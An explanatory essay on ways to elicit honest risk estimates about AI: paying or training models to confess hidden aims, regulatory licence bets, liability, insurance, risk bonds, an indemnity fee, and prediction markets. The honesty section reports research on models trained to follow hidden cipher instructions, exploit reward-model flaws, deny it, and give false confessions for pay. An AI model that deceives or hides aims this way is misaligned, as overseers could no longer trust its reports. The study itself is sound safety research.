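Being honest with a model also limits how developers can test it. Developers want to know how a model responds to every plausible input, including a fraudulent offer. Redwood Research would allow such tests if the developer had warned the model to expect lies of this kind, but that model could no longer trust a genuine offer. Redwood expects that developers will rarely need to run these tests on a model that must also trust genuine offers.

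A payment for confessing can also encourage false confessions. If the offer is generous and the developer can't check the answer, a model with harmless aims may claim to have harmful ones, perhaps to direct the money to a good cause. Paying only for evidence that investigators can verify reduces this risk, but it excludes a model that knows its aims but can't prove them. A deal also doesn't guarantee an accurate probability, because a model that is unsure of its own aims may be paid more for a dramatic account than for reporting a 30% chance that something is wrong.

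### Honesty training without payment

A developer can also try to make a model more honest without offering it anything. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared methods on five kinds of dishonesty by Claude models. In one, the prompt gave the model a role that pressed it to lie. In another, the researchers had trained a model to follow secret instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. They did not let any method learn from correct answers in the test situations, because a developer would not have those answers when a model has a real hidden aim.

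The most effective training used examples in which the model answered honestly despite a prompt that encouraged deception. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that told the model it was in an "honest-only" mode raised the rate to 65%. Training on unrelated material had a smaller effect, so forgetting how to lie does not fully explain the improvement. More elaborate methods, such as adjusting the model's internal activations, did worse on average.

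The hardest case was a model with a hidden aim. The researchers had described 52 invented flaws in the programs that score models' answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They had trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to hide this. With honesty training, the model answered 36% of questions about its aims honestly, compared with 10% with prompting. Wang and colleagues say even a perfectly honest model might not score 100%, because it is uncertain how well the model knows its own aim.

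Some of the confessions were detailed enough to investigate, including one that listed the chocolate in recipes. Where a developer can check a confession, simpler methods may also be enough. Asking the model the same question four times with an honesty prompt produced at least one honest answer about as often as the best method produced an honest answer in a single try.

The researchers also asked models to judge whether their own earlier statements were false. Given one lie and one honest statement, an unmodified model rated the lie as more likely to be false about 82% of the time, and the best method raised this to 88%. Models trained to lie in one setting often identified the lie as false in another. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had not tried to train models to keep up a lie consistently, as a model with a reason to deceive might.

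The study did not test payments, so it doesn't show that they would work less well than these methods. Honesty training has a practical advantage because it doesn't require the model to trust a promise or want anything the developer can provide. But the developer has to rely on the training carrying over to lies that nobody can check. A model might learn to confess to the kinds of deception in its training examples and still conceal an aim unlike any in those examples.

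## Contracts and markets that make developers stake money

The company that builds a language model has something to lose, even if the model itself may not. So far, though, companies' public statements about risk are often too vague to bet on. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, rated some risks "very low" or "low". A scoring rule can't be applied to these ratings because they don't give probabilities. Suppose a developer rates the risk of twenty models "very low" and one of them causes a serious incident. The ratings look accurate if "very low" means 5% and far too low if it means 0.1%, and the developer can choose the meaning afterwards.

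Most of the numbers developers publish are test results, such as the share of simulated attacks a model completed. These don't measure the probability of harm after release. Heads of AI companies have given odds of catastrophe in interviews, but these usually concern AI as a whole and don't define catastrophe or set a date, so nobody could settle a bet on them. System cards don't normally include the probability that a particular model will cause a serious incident.

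A company could keep its verbal ratings and make them testable by publishing the probability range each one stands for. If "very low" means less than 1%, a developer that believes its rating should prefer a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of a prize to a ticket that pays the same prize if an incident occurs. This assumes that an incident wouldn't change what the prize is worth to the developer.

### Licences as bets

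Singh and colleagues propose making the bet a condition of entering the market. An AI provider pays a fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence limits what the provider can charge, and the limit depends on how the model performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator sees only the model's outputs, not its weights or training data.

Suppose the fee is $900,000, and a licence is worth $1 million if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. The licence is worth the fee divided by 0.9 after a clean test. If the model fails a share f of such tests, the provider's expected profit is

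(1 − f) × $1,000,000 − $900,000 = $100,000 − f × $1,000,000.

A provider whose model fails 5% of tests expects to make $50,000, and one whose model fails 20% expects to lose $100,000. Only providers with a failure rate below 10% have a reason to apply, so those that know their model fails more often stay away, and the regulator doesn't have to ask for the rate.

With a single test, however, a model that fails 20% of the time still has an 80% chance of passing. Singh and colleagues also describe licences whose value builds up over many tests. In this example, the value starts at the fee, and each test multiplies it by

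1 + λ(h − 0.9),

where h is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The provider chooses λ, which sets how much of the licence's value it risks on each test. The highest possible λ, 1/0.9, gives the all-or-nothing licence above. If λ is 5/9, a pass raises the value by about 5.6% and a failure halves it. A model that fails 10 of 200 tests then ends with a licence worth about 28 times the fee. For a model with a 20% failure rate, each test multiplies the expected value by 1 − 0.1λ, so the provider expects to lose whatever λ it chooses.

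A provider that wants to maximise its licence's long-run growth rate should choose λ = (0.1 − f)/0.09, which reveals its failure rate f. This is Kelly's rule for sizing bets, and it gives the same incentive as the logarithmic scoring rule. A provider that cares only about expected money would choose the highest λ, which reveals only that its failure rate is below 10%. In practice the regulator caps the licence's value, which makes smaller bets more attractive but means that λ no longer exactly reveals the failure rate. The scheme is therefore better at keeping bad models out than at eliciting a probability.

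The cap also limits how often the regulator makes mistakes. A non-compliant provider's licence is worth no more than the fee on average, so its chance of reaching the cap is at most the fee divided by the cap. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, as in one of the paper's experiments, that chance is at most 6%.

### Mixing two bad models

Singh and colleagues prove that this approach can't enforce some requirements exactly. Suppose a regulator requires a model to give dangerous help in fewer than 3% of tests on biological weapons and fewer than 3% of tests on hacking. Model A does so in 4% of the biology tests and none of the hacking tests, and model B does the reverse. Neither model complies. But if a provider sends each query to A or B at random with equal probability, the service gives dangerous help in 2% of each kind of test, which meets the requirement.

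A licence's expected value for the mixed service is the average of its expected values for A and B. If a licence loses money on average for each model, it also does for the mixture. The regulator therefore can't design a menu that attracts the mixture and deters both A and B, even though its requirement treats the mixture differently from the two models.

The theorem is that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. The set is convex if any mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its boundary, so that a model exactly at the limit fails. The argument about averages shows why convexity is necessary. Together, the two conditions are sufficient because a flat surface can then separate any compliant result from all the non-compliant ones, and the regulator can turn that surface into a licence.

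This is a problem for regulation by checklist. A provider fails a checklist if it fails any item, and the set of results that fail at least one item usually isn't convex, even when the set of results that fail each individual item is. Minimum standards for the worst-served group of users have the same problem. Singh and colleagues suggest either treating all mixtures of bad results as non-compliant or replacing the requirement with one that has a convex set, such as a weighted average.

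Both remedies have a drawback in the example. If the regulator averages the two rates and keeps the 3% limit, model A passes with an average of 2%, despite its 4% rate on biology. If the regulator lowers the limit so that an average of 2% fails, it also excludes a model that met the original requirement by giving dangerous help in 2.5% of each kind of test.

Whether mixing counts as cheating depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. If the rule limits errors in loan decisions, a service that picks between two models at random may give each group of customers an acceptable error rate. Mixing is much worse for dangerous requests, because an attacker who reaches the safer model can ask again until the other one answers.

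Singh and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulation with three possible test results. The regulator forbade three distributions, each giving two of the results a 35% chance and the other 30%. A provider that mixed them equally produced each result a third of the time. This provider earned a licence when the regulator tested it against each forbidden distribution separately, but had no reason to apply when the regulator tested it against every mixture of the three.

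Another experiment used Waterbirds, an image set in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data have a water background. An ordinarily trained model tends to rely on the background, while the compliant model was trained to rely on it less. After 300 samples used to set up the test, the compliant model's licence rose to the cap of 250, and the ordinary model never recovered its fee of 15. The compliant model gained mainly on hard images, such as waterbirds on land. This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers built the forbidden set from an ordinarily trained model and random guesses. A real regulator would rarely have such a good example of what it wants to exclude.

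In the last experiment, the regulator required the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions to be below 60 percentage points. The licence used a simpler measure, whether the decisions for one member of each group differed. With the rates in the simulation, decisions differ with probability 0.18 + 0.8 × gap, so a provider with a gap of 55 points would see them differ 62% of the time and lose money even though it complied. Providers began to take part at a gap of about 45 points, so the licence kept out those that broke the requirement but would also keep out some that met it.

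These experiments test the mathematics on simulated providers that respond rationally, not on real companies. A company might accept a loss on the licence if entering the market helped it raise money from investors. The menu deters a bad provider only if the licence covers most of what the provider could gain and the model behaves in the tests as it will after release.

Bankruptcy isn't a serious problem here, because the provider pays in advance and can't lose more than the fee. But the licence involves no payment after the tests, so it gives the provider no extra reason to prevent a model that passes them from later causing a catastrophe.

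### Harm larger than the company

A court can impose a payment after a catastrophe, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $500 million, because a court can't collect more than $50 billion. If a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk, it reduces the expected harm by $5 billion a year but the developer's expected liability by only $250 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

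Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The problem affects scoring rules and tickets equally. If a developer worth $50 billion sells tickets on a catastrophe that then happens, it loses $50 billion whether it sold $50 billion of tickets or $1 trillion, so an elicitor learns nothing about the developer's beliefs from the extra tickets.

One response is to charge the developer for smaller incidents, while it can still pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, discusses legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages on harms that tend to accompany uninsurable risks. If the developer has a 50% chance each year of such an incident, a court would have to impose $20 billion for each one to charge it the full $10 billion of expected harm. Trout objects that such damages might violate constitutional limits and that courts would poorly estimate the link between the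 smaller harms and the uninsurable risks. Developers might also decide that spending on lawyers protects them better than spending on safety.

Insurance makes the insurer's assets available to pay for harm, as well as the developer's. Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $100 billion of cover in addition to its own $50 billion in assets. The table assumes that the premium equals the insurer's expected loss, and that the insurer notices if the developer becomes safer. The last row is for a government scheme that charges the developer in advance for all the expected harm and takes over its liability.

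| Arrangement | Developer's expected annual cost | Annual saving if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Liability plus $100 billion of compulsory insurance | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Advance fee for the whole expected harm | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Even with the compulsory insurance, the $1 billion safety measure isn't worth buying. If insurance weren't compulsory, the developer would have little reason to buy more than $50 billion of cover, because any more would protect the victims and not its own assets.

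A premium still indicates how likely the insurer thinks a claim is. An insurer that charges $1 billion for the $100 billion of cover probably puts the chance of a full claim at no more than 1%, since it also has to meet its costs. It loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to inspect the developer and offer a lower premium for better safeguards. But the premium reflects only losses up to the limit, because the insurer pays $100 billion whether a catastrophe costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Insurers can also go bankrupt, especially if one flaw in a widely used model leads to claims on many policies at once.

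### Risk bonds

An AI risk bond would adapt the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a trust for a year. If a specified AI disaster happens, the trust pays the money to victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest. The developer pays the extra interest needed to attract them.

Suppose a safe bond pays 4% and the AI bond pays 6%. Investors who care only about expected money are indifferent between them when (1 − p) × 1.06 = 1.04, where p is the chance of a disaster, so p is about 1.9%. Real investors would probably want extra return for the risk, in which case they think the chance of a disaster is below 1.9%. If the bond trades publicly, anyone can follow its price.

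Since the trust already holds the money, victims don't depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent. But a $1 billion bond pays $1 billion, however large the disaster. Like a premium, the bond's price gives information about whether the specified event will happen, but little about how much worse it could be. A developer that wants a cheaper bond also has a reason to hide evidence from investors, or to hide an incident that would trigger the payment.

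Like Caplan's bet on the end of the world, a bond can't price the risk of human extinction, because extinction would make the investors' alternatives worthless too. Investors would ask for more interest only if they feared disasters that some people would survive and be able to collect after.

### An indemnity fee

Trout proposes compulsory insurance from the government, with a fee based on the estimated risk. Developers would pay for each training run above a certain amount of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. In return, the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and the probabilities would come from a survey of experts, including the developers.

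The United States already indemnifies nuclear power operators, but Trout points out that the government set their fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed amounts. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely. A fee based on risk estimates could reward both smaller plants and safer operation.

Respondents to the survey would regularly, for example every year, answer questions such as how likely a given disaster is within a given time for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Trout would pay them using Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. This lets the agency pay for estimates of disasters that have never happened. A developer could also share its risk estimate without disclosing the secret test results behind it.

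But developers would gain by understating the probability of disaster. Suppose the agency averages 100 answers, and a developer believes that the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1%. If it reports 0.2%, the average falls by 0.008 percentage points and the developer's fee falls by $80 million. To deter this, the agency would have to cut the developer's Truth Serum payment by more than $80 million for lying, which seems impractical for a survey with 100 respondents.

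Trout's other remedy is to leave a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. A developer then cannot lower its fee by lying, though developers could still agree to report low figures for one another. Trout argues that such an agreement would be unstable, because each developer could break it and raise its competitors' fees. But developers who want to raise their competitors' fees also have a reason to exaggerate. Each developer's fee would also ignore the estimate of the people who know most about its model.

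To make honesty the expected behaviour, Trout wants the vast majority of respondents to be independent experts, which further reduces the influence of developers' private information. If ten developers report 5% and ninety outsiders report 1%, the average is only 1.4%. The proof behind the Truth Serum also doesn't fit a lone insider well, since it assumes that respondents form their impressions in similar ways. These problems weaken the main argument for surveying developers.

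Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, but also mentions individual fees. If two developers use the same amount of compute and pay the same fee, the one that improves its safeguards gets no advantage over the one that doesn't. Trout finds the same fault in the nuclear scheme. An individual fee would avoid this only if the outside experts could tell which developer was safer.

Trout would ban collusion, reward people who report it, and stop participants from surveying the experts privately just before the official survey, which would let respondents predict the answers without using their own knowledge. The fees could pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which adds more public money to projects with many contributors. Under its usual formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If nine developers give $10,000 each,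 the project receives $810,000, of which the government provides $720,000, but if one developer gives $90,000, the government adds nothing. Developers' contributions would also show which research they expect to lower their fees. However, developers could collect public money by agreeing to fund one another's projects.

The fee handles limited liability better than insurance or bonds, since the developer pays before anything goes wrong. It could even discourage a risk of extinction. Trout notes that the government couldn't pay for that harm either, but the fee works like a tax, so it affects the developer regardless. However, nothing corrects a fee that is too low. An insurer that underprices a common risk soon loses money, whereas the agency could charge a tenth of the right fee for decades and see no sign of the mistake. Trout acknowledges that the Truth Serum and quadratic financing both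 need more testing.

### Employees who trade on what they know

Public prediction markets provide a price without a survey or a compulsory scheme. Traders buy and sell tickets, which US regulators call event contracts. Mondaq's *Game Changer* reports that US exchanges listed an average of five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and roughly 1,600 in 2025. Contracts on AI companies might cover when a model will launch, which company will lead a benchmark, or whether a serious incident will happen.

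The people who know most about a company's plans often work there. An employee who knows that a launch has been postponed can sell contracts that pay out only if it happens on time, getting 60 cents for each one that will soon be worth nothing. These sales make the price more accurate, which helps customers who rely on it to plan. But in February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee over the use of confidential information on prediction markets. If nobody with inside knowledge trades, the price may only average outsiders' guesses.

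But the employee is using information that belongs to the company, and the profit comes from the traders on the other side. If one seller in five knows that the launch is off, and a ticket from any other seller is worth 60 cents, a ticket from a random seller is worth 48 cents. Buyers who realise this will offer less, and honest traders may leave. An employee with a large bet also has a reason to keep the news secret until the trade is complete, or to cause a delay.

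I think the case against insider trading is stronger for launch dates than for hidden dangers, because the public gains little from learning of a postponement a few weeks early and far more from learning of a danger. If traders put the chance of a serious incident at 2% and an engineer believes it is 10%, the engineer's purchases could raise the price and warn others. But the engineer would then profit if the incident happened, and others couldn't tell from the higher price what was wrong. A reward for reporting the danger to a regulator would be better, because the engineer could collect it even if the report prevented the incident.

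A company can forbid employees to trade on confidential information, or to trade any contract about the company. The broader ban is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what the employee knew. But it doesn't cover friends, contractors or business partners, who may know just as much.

Anyone can look for insider trades in the records of markets that run on a blockchain, such as Polymarket. These records show what each cryptocurrency wallet bought and when, but not who owns the wallet. A new wallet that makes a large, successful bet just before an announcement looks suspicious, but some of these bets win by luck. Suppose 2,000 new wallets each buy one 10-cent ticket, all on unrelated events. If the prices are accurate, about 200 of the wallets will win, and each will multiply its money by ten. An analyst who lists only the winners will find about 200 apparent insiders.

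The comparison should include the losing wallets. If 300 of the 2,000 win, luck is an unlikely explanation, but the analyst still can't tell which winners knew something. Bets on a single launch are harder to judge, because they all win or lose together. Fifty successful wallets might belong to one employee, or to fifty people who read the same public rumour.

An exchange that knows its customers can investigate further. Katten's *Know The Outcome?* (2026) describes how the exchange Kalshi caught an editor for a YouTube channel who had bet on what its videos would contain. Kalshi investigated because the editor had an almost perfect record on unlikely outcomes. It took back about $5,400 in profits, fined the editor $15,000 and suspended them for two years. With those amounts, and ignoring the suspension, the trades would have been profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught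 was below about 26%.

Regulators should also get better data. In November 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees these exchanges, published a reporting rule for certain event contracts. It comes with a guidebook on information that identifies traders, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*. Some of the rule's requirements won't take effect before July 2027.

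### Traders who control the outcome

A trader can also profit without misusing anyone else's secrets. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading* describes the CFTC's first case of alleged market manipulation in a prediction market, which the agency settled in July 2026. George Santos, a former member of Congress, traded tickets on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. He bought tickets that would pay if he went, then asked on social media which suit he should wear. The price rose and he sold at a profit. He later posted a video insisting he would attend, and about 40 minutes afterwards began buying tickets that would pay if he did not. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching from an airport, and sold those tickets at a profit too.

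The CFTC found that Santos had traded on an event he could influence and had acted to move the price. Insider-trading rules didn't apply, because he was trading on his own information. He gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. Without the ban, that penalty would not deter a trader who expects to get caught less than half the time.

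The head of an AI company could do much the same by buying tickets on a launch and then hinting that the launch was close. An executive who trades for personal gain may also breach a duty to the company, but the company could trade on its own plans without taking information from anyone. The Santos case suggests that the CFTC could still treat such trading as manipulation if the company made misleading statements to move the price.

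Some exchanges go further and ban anyone who can influence an event from trading on it. Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California about $2,250 and suspended him for five years for two trades on his own candidacy. Such a rule makes sense for launches and elections, but it also stops a developer from selling tickets on its own incidents, even though selling them would give it a reason to prevent those incidents. A regulator that wants developers to take such bets would probably have to arrange them outside the public exchanges or get the exchanges to make an exception.

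### The CFTC's rules in 2026

In September 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory on "mention markets", which pay out based on whether a particular person says certain words, attends an event or interacts with someone. National Law Review's *Don't Mention It… The CFTC Places New Guardrails on Mention Markets* explains that US exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Staff may now presume that mention markets fail this test unless the exchange shows otherwise. The advisory creates no new legal obligations.

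If a contract depends on whether OpenAI's chief executive will say "superintelligence" in a speech, he can decide the outcome himself, and assistants who have read the speech know it in advance. An audience member could also settle the bet by asking a question that prompts him to say the word.

Staff will consider whether the person has legal or professional duties that discourage them from acting to settle the bet, whether outsiders could pressure them, and whether others can independently verify what happened. They will also consider the exchange's own controls, and expect it to identify likely insiders. The advisory also warns about small groups that can control an outcome, so it is relevant to a contract on a model's launch date, even though that isn't strictly a mention market. A launch contract should do better than a speech contract on most of these points, because delaying a major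 product for a bet would be costly and anyone can check whether the model is available.

How well a contract on safety incidents works depends on how it settles. If it settles on the developer's own announcement, a few people control the result and may be able to conceal an incident. Using an independent investigator with access to the evidence would make it more like most event contracts, which settle on economic statistics and election results.

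On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on when event contracts are contrary to the public interest. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule will limit contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. The rule defines gaming as the game itself, such as a sports match, and rejects a broader definition based on gambling. This helps contracts on AI companies, because a contract on a model launch doesn't count as gaming merely because people bet on it.

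The CFTC's June proposal would generally exclude some kinds of contract from this review, including those on economic and financial indicators and on election results, according to Free Writings' *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026). A contract like MacAskill and Moll's bet on economic growth would fit the first category. The proposal also disfavored contracts on games of pure chance, such as roulette, because they provide no useful information. By that standard, a well-defined contract on AI incidents could reasonably be considered in the public interest.

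Contracts on the most serious AI risks may still be hard to list. A contract on whether terrorists will use an AI model in an attack clearly relates to terrorism. The statute behind the rule also mentions activity that is illegal under federal or state law, so a contract on whether an AI agent will break into a government computer might come under review too. Much would depend on when a contract "involves" one of these activities, which the CFTC (2026) addressed in its June proposal. The contracts from which regulators would learn the most about catastrophic risk are therefore among the most likely to fall under the rule. That is understandable, because they might reward someone for causing the harm.

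The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, but it may not last. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to overturn it, though the president could veto that. Several states are also in court over whether they can regulate sports contracts as gambling, and the Supreme Court may have to decide.

It is also unclear which agency would regulate contracts on a single company. In March 2026 the CFTC noted that some event contracts might count as security-based swaps, which the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates. A contract on an AI company's revenue seems more likely to qualify than one on a benchmark result. A contract on a serious incident could also qualify if the incident would directly affect the company's finances, and a contract on an incident without that effect would hardly be a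 useful test of what the developer believes about catastrophic risk.
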